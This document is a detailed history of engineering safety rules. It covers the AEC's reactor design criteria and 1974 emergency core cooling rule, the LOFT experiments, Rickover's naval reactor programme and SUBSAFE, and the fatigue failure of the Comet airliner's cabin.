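The Atomic Industrial Forum and Westinghouse each wanted changes to 68 of the 70 criteria in the 1967 draft. They complained mostly about loose words such as "appropriate" and "considerable", which the staff had chosen in order to leave room for engineering judgment. Stephen Hanauer, then a member of the ACRS, called the criteria "pious platitudes" but saw no great harm in them.

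The criteria were part of an approach that the AEC called defence in depth. A company first had to prevent accidents by designing, building and running its plant properly. It also had to install systems that would shut the reactor down when something went wrong. Finally, it had to assume that a serious accident would happen anyway, however unlikely, and provide equipment to limit the damage, including emergency cooling.

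### One failure at a time

Hanauer's description was unfair to at least one of the rules. Under the single-failure criterion, a safety system must still work when any one of its components fails. The 1965 draft applied it to control-rod faults and to the systems that shut the reactor down. Wellock describes how the AEC extended it in 1967 to electric power, the removal of decay heat, and the cooling of the core and containment.

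To apply the criterion to a broken pipe, an engineer assumes the break, goes through the pumps, valves and generators one at a time, and finds the one whose loss would do the most harm. The remaining equipment has to be able to cool the core. In practice this usually means installing at least two of everything important. The criterion suited regulators in the 1960s because an engineer could use the plant's drawings to check whether it was met, without failure statistics.

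But passing the check does not tell anyone how much safer the second pump makes the plant. Suppose that two backup pumps each fail once in every 100 times that operators need them. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that stops both pumps, such as a flood or a mistake in the maintenance instructions. With q for the chance that one pump fails and β for the share of failures with a common cause, the chance of losing both is

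$$\beta q + \big[(1-\beta)\,q\big]^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.0011$$

or about once in 925 times. The second pump has cut the failure rate by a factor of nine, when it seemed to cut it by a hundred. A third identical pump would hardly help, since the shared cause alone still disables all three once in 1,000 times. It would be better to make one of the pumps a different type, in another room and with its own power supply.

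At a reactor in West Germany, a manufacturing defect had disabled the relays meant to trigger an emergency shutdown. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, took failures of this kind into account and estimated in 1969 that a shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. General Electric claimed that the odds of a routine upset coinciding with a failed shutdown were below one in 400 trillion, a figure Hanauer called "nonsense".

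The AEC's definition partly covered the problem because it counted several failures with one cause as a single failure, but designers could apply it only to causes they had thought of. Walker notes that the staff admitted in 1971 that it still had no criterion for failures that disable backups together. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant exposed this gap four years later. The staff had also required two outside power lines for each plant, as the ACRS wanted, but accepted the industry's view that the lines could share towers.

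### Water that missed the core

After a set of small experiments went badly, regulators wrote much more detailed rules than these for emergency cooling, which was by then the main protection against a core melt. In a pressurised-water reactor, emergency water typically enters through the inlet pipes, runs down a gap between the vessel wall and the core, and rises through the fuel.

In November and December 1970 the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, which had taken over much of the AEC's safety research, ran four tests on semiscale, a rig with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. The researchers let the hot water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. In February 1971 the company reported "little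 or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

The rig was a poor model of a commercial plant because it had only one cooling loop instead of two to four, so its emergency water had fewer ways to reach the core. But the researchers had not expected the result, and it cast doubt on the calculations that companies used for real plants. One of the scientists told a reporter he was fairly sure they could flood a reactor core, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

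At about the same time, researchers at Oak Ridge found problems with the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the fuel. Industry tests had indicated that overheated cladding would swell by no more than 60 percent, but the researchers found that it could swell by more than 100 percent, enough to obstruct the flow of water. Manufacturers said that cladding would survive up to 2,700°F, but the researchers found that it became seriously brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

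Hanauer, who had moved to the AEC's staff, led a task force on the problem. He soon learned that the Idaho researchers had dismantled the semiscale rig to build a better one, that there was no money to reassemble it, and that eight of the twelve people working on these supporting tests were about to lose their jobs. The AEC tried to keep the test results quiet. It did not tell Congress's atomic energy committee about them until two committee members had heard of them on a visit to Idaho. On 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page.

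### The interim criteria

On 19 June 1971, before the task force had finished, the AEC announced interim criteria for emergency cooling. A company had to calculate what would happen after a break in a cooling pipe and show that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F, that water would cool the cladding before it turned brittle, and that no more than 1 percent of it would react with steam. To account for the semiscale result, the AEC required companies to assume that all the emergency water injected during the blowdown, while the reactor was emptying through the break, would be lost. This was a quarter to a third of the total.

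I think this was a sensible response to ignorance. Nobody could calculate how much water would bypass the core, so the AEC assumed that none of the early water reached the core and required the plant to cope with the rest. Some plants could comply only by running at lower power. The expected cut was 7 or 8 percent at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida and 2 percent at Indian Point II.

According to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the AEC said that it had to act at once on new information from semiscale and from the industry. Walker thinks its reasons were mainly political. More than fifty applications were waiting, several regions were short of electricity, and Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing delays. The AEC also wanted to reassure its own licensing boards, but within six months the board for Indian Point II announced that it lacked enough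 information about emergency cooling to grant a licence.

The best-known critic was the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race. In July 1971 it wrote that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in an accident and called for a halt to new operating licences. In October it criticised the interim criteria, objecting that the 2,300°F limit was too high, that the computer programs were "highly inadequate", and that the AEC simply assumed the fuel would keep its shape.

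Walker points out that the group had no new data. Its first claim, that cooling would probably fail in a power station, was also too strong, because one small single-loop rig could not show this and other experiments had gone as predicted. But its criticisms of the criteria were harder to dismiss. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, privately told the AEC that his staff also doubted whether 2,300°F would always prevent brittleness and wondered how the criteria would keep the fuel in shape. Members of Hanauer's task force disagreed about how far to trust the programs.

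### Two years of hearings

The AEC opened a public hearing on the criteria in January 1972. It lasted 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the Federal Register. The main participants were the AEC's staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities, and a coalition of about 60 organisations and individuals called the Consolidated National Intervenors.

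Much of the dispute was about whether to trust calculations that nobody had checked against a real accident. The AEC's staff relied on pessimistic assumptions. If engineers made one at each uncertain step, the calculated temperature should come out higher than the true one. This works well for known uncertainties, such as the exact amount of decay heat, but less well for surprises like the one at semiscale, because engineers cannot make a pessimistic assumption about an effect they have not thought of.

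Manufacturers had long argued that the accident was unrealistic. The AEC assumed that the largest pipe would snap in two instantly, with water pouring from both ends. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on safety research, had told the regulators in 1968 that "things don't break that way". He may well have been right, but the AEC was using the largest break as a severe test of the cooling equipment, so the accident did not need to be likely. General Electric had made a better objection in the 1960s when it argued that the AEC's fixed list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could turn into serious ones.

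The hearing also damaged the AEC's reputation. Wellock reports that opponents accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. In 1973 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader sued to stop plants licensed under the interim criteria from operating. The complaint, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), alleged that the AEC had ignored both the ACRS and the people running its own cooling research.

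This was an exaggeration in the case of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which had broadly approved the interim criteria as long as the AEC treated them as temporary. In September 1973 the committee wrote that companies should keep looking for ways to improve the cooling equipment, even in plants that already appeared to meet the criteria. Neither set of criteria required this, and a fixed limit gives a company little reason to do it once its calculations meet that limit.

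### The 1974 rule

The AEC issued its decision on 28 December 1973 and published the rule a week later. The limits are in 10 CFR 50.46, and an attachment called Appendix K specifies how to do the calculation. The table gives the main requirements:

| What the company must show or assume | Why |
|---|---|
| The hottest cladding stays at or below 2,200°F | Hotter cladding can turn brittle within minutes |
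| No part of the cladding is more than 17 percent oxidised | It must still be able to bend a little after cooling |
| The cladding makes no more than 1 percent of the hydrogen it could | Hydrogen can burn or explode |
| The reactor was running at 102 percent of its licensed power | Instruments are slightly inaccurate |
| Decay heat is 1.2 times the standard value | This was the upper limit of the uncertainty |
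| Emergency water injected during the bypass period is lost | Semiscale |
| Fuel that has dried out does not get properly wet again during the blowdown | Nobody had an accepted way to calculate this cooling |
| The most damaging single failure has disabled part of the cooling equipment | The single-failure criterion |

The rule also required that the fuel keep a shape that water could cool and that the cooling continue for as long as the core needed it.

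*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) uses the hearing record to trace the origin of the two cladding limits. It explains that hot steam turns the outside of the cladding into a brittle oxide. The layer of metal beneath the oxide contains so much oxygen that it is brittle too, and only the remaining metal can bend. At Oak Ridge, D. O. Hobson heated tubes in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into rings and crushed the rings.

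The thickness of the remaining metal was a good guide to whether a ring would bend or snap for tubes heated to 2,200°F or less, but not for tubes heated to 2,400°F. Six samples spent only two minutes at 2,400°F, and all of them snapped without bending, although more than 65 percent of the wall should still have been flexible. This is probably because hotter metal dissolves more oxygen, which makes the remaining metal brittle too once it exceeds about 0.7 percent by weight. The AEC therefore set the limit at 2,200°F. Hache and Chung found that preventing a runaway reaction between zirconium and steam was a secondary concern, which alone would have allowed a somewhat higher limit.

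The 17 percent limit comes from the same crushing tests. At 275°F, roughly the temperature of the boiling water that refloods the core, rings lost all their flexibility once the brittle layers made up 44 percent of the original wall. The staff converted this into the share of the metal that would have turned to oxide if all the absorbed oxygen had formed oxide. The result was about 17 percent, or a tenth of a millimetre in a typical tube. This limit is valid only when used with the 1962 equation that Appendix K prescribes for the reaction. A more accurate equation would have given a lower limit.

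For decay heat, the AEC started from a draft standard that the American Nuclear Society had prepared in 1971 and added 20 percent. One minute after shutdown, a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 93 megawatts by the simpler formula from the 1955 Geneva paper, so adding 20 percent leaves about 19 more megawatts for the emergency water to remove. Companies also had to assume that the reactor had been running forever, which the AEC thought overstated the heat by another 5 to 15 percent.

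The commissioners had evidence for a looser limit on the cladding but chose not to use it. In tests, hot cladding tubes plunged into cold water survived well beyond the proposed limits. But those tubes were free to shrink, whereas grids hold the rods in a reactor in place, and the rods may press against each other. The commissioners found the test results reassuring but did not rely on them, because they did not believe anyone knew the forces inside a damaged core well enough.

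Later experiments supported their caution. In the early 1980s Japanese researchers clamped the tubes before cooling them, and most of the apparent margin disappeared, though the 17 percent limit was still just about adequate. The commissioners had missed the effect of hydrogen, which cladding absorbs during years of normal use and near a burst in an accident. Above about 700 parts per million, hydrogen can make cladding brittle even when it is less than 17 percent oxidised. Hache and Chung think that nobody at the hearing properly understood this effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed revising the limits to account for newly discovered ways in which cladding becomes brittle.

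### LOFT

The AEC wrote the 1974 rule without the experiment it had counted on for a decade. It had originally planned the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) as a deliberate core melt, in which operators would drain the cooling water from a 50-megawatt reactor in Idaho, let the fuel melt and measure what escaped. The test was due by 1965 but was repeatedly delayed.

In 1967 the AEC changed the purpose of LOFT because it now cared more about whether emergency cooling could prevent a melt than about what a melt would do. The redesign brought construction almost to a halt for two years. The Phillips Petroleum Company, which ran the project, then expected to begin tests with a nuclear core in 1971. By early 1970 the AEC did not expect the most important of these tests before late 1974.

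Walker gives several reasons for the delays besides the redesign. The AEC thought Phillips managed the work badly and did not hire enough good engineers. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development for the AEC, insisted that LOFT meet strict quality standards. Phillips objected that this made little sense for a reactor built for accident tests, but Shaw had seen bad valves delay another test reactor and did not want a faulty part to spoil the results. He also moved money to the breeder reactor, which was the AEC's priority. Spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. When the AEC requested more, the government's budget office asked why it needed safety research on reactors it was already licensing as safe.

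LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core on 9 December 1978, when about 70 commercial reactors were already operating in the United States. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) describes this test, L2-2, and the next one, L2-3, on 12 May 1979. Both simulated a complete break in one of a large plant's four inlet pipes, with part of the emergency cooling not working.

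| | L2-2 | L2-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power (megawatts of heat) | 24.9 | 36.7 |
| Highest measured cladding temperature | 960°F | 1,186°F |
| Time of that peak | 5.8 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Cladding first back at water temperature throughout the core | 8.0 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Emergency water starts to enter | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Core full of water again | 55 seconds | 55 seconds |

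The cladding cooled before any emergency water arrived. For the first three or four seconds, water that had not yet started to boil rushed out of the broken inlet pipe. Then hotter water from the core reached the break and began to turn to steam, which sharply reduced the outflow. The pumps in the unbroken loop were still running, so more water was now entering the vessel than leaving it, and the excess went down the gap and up through the fuel.

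Hardly anyone had predicted this. The Idaho team's computer program overpredicted maximum temperatures in L2-3 by about 180°F in most of the core, and it did not predict the early cooling in either test. After L2-2, the team adjusted how the program calculated the flow through the break until it reproduced what had happened. When they applied the adjusted program to L2-3, the predicted peak temperature was closer to the measured one, but the program still did not predict the early cooling.

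*Supplement to Quick Look Report for LOFT LOCE L2-3* (Reeder, 1979) compares the measurements with predictions that other organisations also submitted for L2-3. Two of these organisations used the kind of model that companies used for licensing, and their models put the peak at 36 and 46 seconds. It came at 5 seconds. This is not surprising, since Appendix K did not allow companies to assume that the fuel would get properly wet again during the blowdown, as it did in LOFT.

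So the licensing approach predicted the course of the accident incorrectly, but erred on the safe side. In test L2-3, the fuel produced about as much heat per foot as the hottest fuel in a commercial plant, yet the highest measured temperature was about 1,000°F below the limit. This is good evidence that Appendix K left a large margin for this particular accident.

The margin was smaller in less favourable conditions. The sensors on the outside of the rods may have helped to cool them, so rods without sensors could have been hotter. In 1982 the operators ran a harsher test, L2-5, with the pumps switched off and some of the emergency water delayed. This time the early cooling did not protect the core. The cladding reached about 1,480°F after 28 seconds, and emergency water then cooled it within about 70 seconds of the break. L2-5 tested the emergency cooling better than L2-3 had, and the cladding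 stayed about 700°F below the limit.

Leach and Linebarger concluded that the early cooling would probably occur in a large plant too, and that licensing calculations were therefore more cautious than people had thought. Their case for the large plant is weaker than their case for LOFT because it depends on the same computer model that had just failed to predict the early cooling in L2-3. LOFT's core was also less than half as tall as a commercial one, and the first two tests did not use pressurised fuel rods, which are more likely to swell and burst when they overheat.

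LOFT had also concentrated on very large breaks. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, which involved a small leak, the researchers quickly turned to small breaks and found that their programs predicted these less well. The project eventually returned to something like its original purpose. In its last experiment, which an international group paid for in July 1985, the operators let part of the core overheat until some of it melted.

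### Realistic calculations

In September 1988 the NRC changed the rule to take account of LOFT and many other experiments. Companies could still use Appendix K, or they could calculate what they actually expected to happen, as long as they also estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. The limits remained at 2,200°F and 17 percent.

In its guidance, the NRC took "high probability" to mean 95 percent. Engineers commonly show this by running the calculation 59 times, varying the uncertain inputs at random, and comparing the highest temperature with the limit. If 5 percent of possible outcomes were hotter than a given temperature, the chance that none of the 59 runs would be hotter than it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. The method covers uncertainty only in the inputs that engineers vary, so it would not reveal an effect missing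 from the program.

The change was worth a lot of money to utilities. When a realistic calculation gave a lower temperature than one done under Appendix K, a utility could ask the NRC for permission to run the reactor at higher power. Some did, and part of the margin that LOFT had helped to reveal went into producing more electricity.

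## The US Navy's reactor programme and safety by organisation

The AEC's cooling rules specified which accident a plant had to survive but included little about the people running it. The US Navy's reactor programme, known as Naval Reactors, relied mainly on people and procedure for safety. Hyman Rickover, a Navy captain who had studied reactors at Oak Ridge, set it up in August 1948 and ran it until January 1982. When he started, nobody had built a reactor that could drive a ship.

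### One office for everything

In 1949 Rickover persuaded the Navy and the AEC to put him in charge of submarine reactors at both agencies, so he could settle questions that other officers would have had to negotiate. The organisation, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), still works in much the same way. Engineers at a small headquarters make all the major technical decisions about design, purchasing, operation, maintenance and training. They also post representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors.

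Rickover did not trust suppliers to check their own work. In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst aboard the first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, while it was still at the dock. The shipyard had fitted welded-seam pipe meant for handrails instead of the seamless pipe the design called for. Nobody could tell from the records which other pipes were wrong, so Rickover had all the suspect pipe replaced. Since the late 1950s the programme has also employed a dedicated contractor to oversee the purchase and quality of reactor parts.

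### A full-size plant on land

Westinghouse first built the Nautilus plant in the Idaho desert, inside a section of submarine hull. Some engineers wanted to spread the equipment out for easy access. Rickover insisted on the cramped layout of the real ship, because otherwise they would be testing a different plant. The prototype started up in March 1953. That June the operators ran it at full power for about four days, long enough to cross the Atlantic. Nautilus put to sea in January 1955.

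Three years after this prototype, Harvey Brooks of the ACRS worried that the Fermi reactor had no prototype. Rickover shared Brooks's view of what a prototype is for. In a 1953 memo, Rickover wrote that reactors on paper are always simple, cheap and quick to build, while real ones need an immense amount of work on seemingly trivial items.

He was also developing a second type of reactor, cooled by liquid sodium, for the submarine Seawolf. Its land prototype was the reactor at West Milton that General Electric had put inside a steel containment. Sodium was expected to produce hotter steam and make the plant more efficient. But sodium reacts violently with water, and it stays dangerously radioactive for days after shutdown, so a crew cannot reach a fault quickly. By contrast, the strongest radioactivity in a water-cooled plant's coolant halves every seven seconds.

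During dockside tests in 1956, leaks appeared in Seawolf's steam equipment. Engineers bypassed the leaking part, which reduced the ship's power. Before Seawolf entered service, Rickover decided to replace the whole plant. The submarine used its sodium-cooled reactor for less than two years, and every American nuclear warship since has used pressurised-water reactors.

Rickover accepted large technical risks on land to avoid them at sea. The water-cooled plant was a conservative choice for the crew, but it needed zirconium, a metal that nobody had produced in quantity, and he had to create an industry to supply it.

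His office was also responsible for disposing of old reactors, though its early standards were low. In 1959 the Navy sank Seawolf's sodium reactor in the Atlantic. It now removes the fuel, cuts out the whole reactor compartment and buries it at Hanford. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) counts 145 compartments shipped there by the end of 2025.

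### Choosing and training the crews

Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted to join the programme. Candidates remembered a chair with shortened front legs, and some spent time in a closet for giving a poor answer. The current director, Admiral William Houston, told a Senate subcommittee that he still personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026).

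A new officer spends 24 weeks studying theory at graduate level and another 24 learning to run a working reactor. The officer must qualify on that reactor before going to sea, and then again on the ship. Headquarters also requires an examination for engineering officers and a course for anyone about to take command. Enlisted operators study a simpler version of the theory and must also qualify on a working reactor. The aim is for them to understand why a procedure works, so that they can cope with the unexpected.

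Captains reported reactor problems directly to Rickover as well as through the normal chain of command. Nearly a hundred submarines built from the late 1950s shared one reactor plant design, so a fault on one ship could lead to a repair on all of them.

The programme defined faults broadly. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) explains that in radiation work a "deficiency" includes anything that someone could have done better. As performance improved, managers began to treat smaller and smaller mistakes as "incidents", which require a review by headquarters. An organisation without accidents to learn from can learn a lot this way. But nobody can use the number of incidents to judge whether safety has improved, because the definition keeps changing.

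### Shippingport

In 1953 the Eisenhower administration cancelled a planned reactor for an aircraft carrier, and the AEC turned the project into a power station. It put Rickover in charge because, according to Holl and colleagues, this was the quickest and surest way to get a full-scale plant. Duquesne Light, the Pittsburgh utility, offered to provide the site and the turbine, run the plant and pay part of the reactor's cost.

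Rickover managed Shippingport much as he managed a submarine. His engineers controlled the design, his inspectors watched the suppliers, and Duquesne's operators received naval-style training. After the plant started up in December 1957, he kept a representative there with authority to shut it down. Unlike the submarine work, the project was largely open. Rickover's staff published the design and the test results, and other companies adopted its fuel, uranium oxide in zirconium tubes.

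The utilities that followed Shippingport did not adopt Rickover's system of control. Shippingport's electricity cost roughly ten times as much as power from coal, and the AEC wanted private companies to own and run the next plants. Giving a company more help would make its plant more of a government project, but giving less would reduce the AEC's ability to direct what the company did. Holl and colleagues call this the Shippingport dilemma. The AEC chose to give up much of the direction, and the utilities hired and organised their own staff.

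### Thresher and SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. A Navy court of inquiry thought a pipe joint had probably failed and sprayed seawater into the engine room, where it short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Thresher then had too little power to drive itself to the surface, and ice probably blocked the compressed air that should have emptied its ballast tanks. Some analysts think an electrical failure came first.

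The suspect joints were outside the part of the ship that Rickover controlled. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method and found 14 percent substandard. If the untested joints were similar, more than 400 of the ship's joints were substandard. But the yard had instructions not to let the tests delay the ship, and it left the rest untested.

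Rickover told Congress that the Navy should look beyond a single bad joint, because "we may have forsaken the fundamentals of good engineering". After the accident, his own programme also changed its slow procedures for restarting a reactor so that a crew could regain power sooner.

In December 1963 the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a deliberately narrow programme covering the parts of a submarine that keep water out and the systems a crew needs to recover from flooding. For each of these parts, the shipyard must have what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning a record of a measurement, test or inspection that someone else can check. For a valve in the hull, this could include proof of the alloy, the results of the weld inspection and a pressure test. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the part, even if the work was done well.

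SUBSAFE would not accept a calculation that a joint will fail once in a million dives as evidence, because an inspector cannot verify it. This standard suits a technology with few failure statistics. It also avoids a weakness of the AEC's cooling rule, which depended on computer models of an accident that nobody had seen. But SUBSAFE can only confirm that a submarine matches its design, so engineers still have to get the design right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes submarine operations among five fields that combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks.

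From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. It has lost one since then, Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had postponed much of Scorpion's SUBSAFE work and had not certified the ship. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE cannot account for the whole decline in losses, but the decline is too large to dismiss as evidence that the programme helped.

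The Navy's system depends on honest records. Between 1985 and 2017 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel, many of them for submarine hulls. The paperwork looked complete, so the Navy's checks missed the fraud for three decades. No submarine is known to have failed because of it.

### The reactor record and who can check it

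By April 2026 the Navy's ships had travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). A Navy text in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years* gives totals of 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years. That is more operating time than all American commercial power stations combined.

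The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program states that "there has never been a reactor accident" and claims that no release of radioactivity has harmed people or the environment. An abstract of Rickover's testimony in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1976) makes the more specific claim that no accident had damaged the fuel. If a reactor accident is defined by fuel damage, the loss of the submarine *Thresher* was not one, even though the reactor's shutdown probably contributed to the sinking.

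If the claim is true, the 3/n rule puts the rate of such accidents below about one in 2,600 reactor-years. That limit would still allow about one accident every 26 years in a fleet of 97 reactors, the number operating at the end of 2024. The record is very good, but it is not enough to show that the risk is negligible.

Outsiders have checked parts of the Navy's safety record. The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed American harbours and obtained results consistent with the Navy's. In 1983 federal health researchers examined the Portsmouth shipyard and judged the chance of unreported accidents there "extremely small". Congress's auditors spent 14 months reviewing the programme's laboratories and concluded in 1991 that the laboratories were recording radiation doses accurately. The Navy itself has sampled the seabed around Thresher and Scorpion several times, most recently in 1998,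 and found traces of radioactive cobalt from their cooling systems but nothing from the fuel.

These checks make it hard to believe that the Navy has hidden a melted core, which would have contaminated a ship and required a large repair crew. They provide much less evidence about near misses. Reactor designs and most fault reports are secret. The ACRS and the NRC have reviewed some new naval designs as advisers, but the Navy does not need a licence from them. Even the standard histories have official origins. Duncan wrote *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) for the Energy Department, which runs the programme jointly with the Navy.

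The Navy's treatment of injury claims is a reason for some caution about its other statistics. Its table for the whole history of the programme lists 73 successful claims for radiation injury, all of which the Navy considers unjustified. Since 2023 the Navy has left new claims by veterans out of the table, because it thinks the Department of Veterans Affairs grants them without good medical grounds. The department granted 128 in 2025 alone. The Navy discloses the change in a footnote, and it may well be right about the claims, since most of these claimants had received less than 1 rem over their careers. But an outside regulator would probably not let a company drop claims from its safety record because the company disagreed with the decisions.

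### Rickover's case for organisation

In May 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, a House subcommittee asked Rickover to explain his approach to safety. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, Rickover (1979) reported that the Navy had 115 nuclear submarines in operation. He complained that people always expected him to have a simple gimmick they could copy. He thought the programme worked because its parts depended on each other. These included competent managers, cautious design, close inspection, strict procedures and a willingness to face bad news. He spent most of the testimony on training.

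The accident at Three Mile Island offers some support for Rickover's warning against copying one part of the naval programme. All four operators in the control room had trained and served in the nuclear Navy, but they were working with a utility's control room, procedures and technical support. In 1983 the plant's owner asked Rickover to judge whether the company was fit to run the undamaged reactor next door. *Rickover's Assessment of Three Mile Island* (Rickover, 1983) concluded that it was, based on the company's organisation and senior managers.

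One objection is that naval reactors are easier to keep safe. An early submarine reactor produced about 75 megawatts of heat. An hour after shutdown, it would still give off about 1 megawatt by the 1955 decay-heat formula, compared with 41 megawatts for a 3,000-megawatt power station. A submarine also has seawater around it for cooling and spends much of its time far from any city.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, though. SL-1, the Army reactor that killed three men in 1961, was far smaller than a submarine's. The Soviet Navy ran pressurised-water reactors of a similar size to the American ones and had several serious accidents. In July 1961, eight men died of radiation within weeks of a coolant leak on the submarine K-19. In 1985 a reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok and killed ten. The comparison with the Soviet Navy is probably the best evidence for Rickover's view,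 although Soviet designs were also worse in some respects. K-19, for example, had no proper backup cooling system.

The objections about money and control are harder to answer. The Navy buys reactors for military performance and doesn't have to sell electricity at a competitive price. The U.S. Department of Energy has requested about $2.39 billion for its part of the programme in fiscal year 2027, in addition to what the Navy spends. Rickover also had a single customer, which could standardise its plants and order its crews to follow his procedures. The AEC dealt with dozens of utilities and several competing manufacturers. It could have required better training, but it could not have run every plant from one office without changing who owned the industry.

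### After Rickover

The programme's dependence on one man was a weakness. Rickover stayed in charge until he was 82, and few people could overrule him. In July 1981 he was personally directing a trial of the submarine La Jolla when it briefly lost control of its depth, and investigators blamed his handling of the test. The Navy secretary, John Lehman, was already trying to remove him. Rickover later told Congress that Lehman wanted him out "within three to six months". Rickover's system depended partly on strict control of suppliers, but nobody had applied that control to his own dealings with them. In 1985 Lehman censured him for accepting more than $60,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the Navy.

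President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, the day after Rickover retired. The order kept responsibility for naval reactors in one office and gave each director an eight-year term, and Congress later wrote it into law. Seven directors have succeeded Rickover, with no reported reactor accident.

The programme has had lapses. In 2007 the Navy removed the captain of the submarine Hampton after finding that sailors had skipped checks on the reactor's water and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors from the programme for cheating on examinations at the training site in Charleston. In both cases sailors lacked the honesty and exactness that the training is supposed to instil. The Navy found both problems itself, but the cheating had gone on for about seven years by then.

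The buildings are wearing out too. Houston told the Senate that many key structures date from the late 1940s and that the programme faces about $7 billion in environmental liabilities. GAO, Congress's audit office, says these problems include soil contaminated by past spills of hazardous substances. Only one land prototype still runs. Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*, describe simulators that now provide some of the training, though every operator must still qualify on a real reactor.

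The Navy still loses time at sea because of its own strict certification rules. GAO reports that some attack submarines sit at the pier with their crews because they are no longer certified for normal operations and no shipyard has room to overhaul them. Utilities feared that the AEC would idle their finished plants in a similar way.

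## The Comet, metal fatigue and the fail-safe rule

The US Navy certified each submarine individually, from records of individual parts. Aviation authorities instead approved an airliner's design once, with a type certificate, and mainly required the structure to be stronger than its expected loads required.

### Limit load and the factor of 1.5

An engineer first works out the limit load, the highest load expected in service, and multiplies it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. In the American rules of 1956, one limit load came from a vertical gust of 50 feet per second at cruising speed. In the modern wording of the Code of Federal Regulations (*14 C.F.R. Subpart C*), the structure must carry the limit load without bending permanently and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without breaking. If a sharp pull-up can load the wings with 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, they must not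 break at 3.75 times that weight.

The safety factor allows for rougher air than expected, metal slightly thinner than the drawings specify, and small errors in the calculations. Where strength is especially uncertain, engineers apply a second factor. The Federal Aviation Agency's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 4b* (1963) set an extra factor of at least 1.25 for castings whose failure could bring down the aircraft, because castings vary in strength and can hide flaws. Together, the two factors required such a casting to withstand nearly 1.9 times its limit load.

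None of this requires failure statistics. But the Code of Federal Regulations lets a maker rely on calculation alone only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the method to be reliable.

### The Comet's cabin

Authorities treated cabin pressure in much the same way. Engineers called the normal pressure difference P (8¼ pounds per square inch in the Comet). British rules required the cabin to withstand 1⅓ P, or 11 pounds, without stretching permanently, and not to break below 2 P.

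De Havilland went further, according to the official inquiry report, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955). The company designed the cabin for 2½ P and tested two long sections of it to 2 P. It wanted a larger margin against windows, doors and hatches blowing out. It also believed that a cabin which survived 2 P undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service, and the Air Registration Board and other experts agreed.

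Fatigue is the cracking of a material under repeated loads. A load far too small to break a part at once can crack it after thousands of repetitions, and in aluminium alloys even low stresses will generally cause cracks if repeated enough times. A cabin goes through one large pressure cycle on every flight. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, British rules already required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote". But they did not require a fatigue test of the cabin.

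A cabin can have a high bursting pressure and still have a short fatigue life, because the stress in its skin is uneven. The skin has to carry its load around each window, so stress builds up at the corners. As the pressure rises towards bursting, the metal at a corner stretches a little and the metal around it takes over some of the load. One small overstressed spot therefore hardly lowers the bursting pressure, but it is just where a fatigue crack will start. As a rough guide, the number of cycles N that a part survives depends on the local stress σ like this:

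$$N \propto \sigma^{-m}$$

If m is 5, a plausible value for aluminium structures, a stress 50 percent higher shortens the life by a factor of nearly eight.

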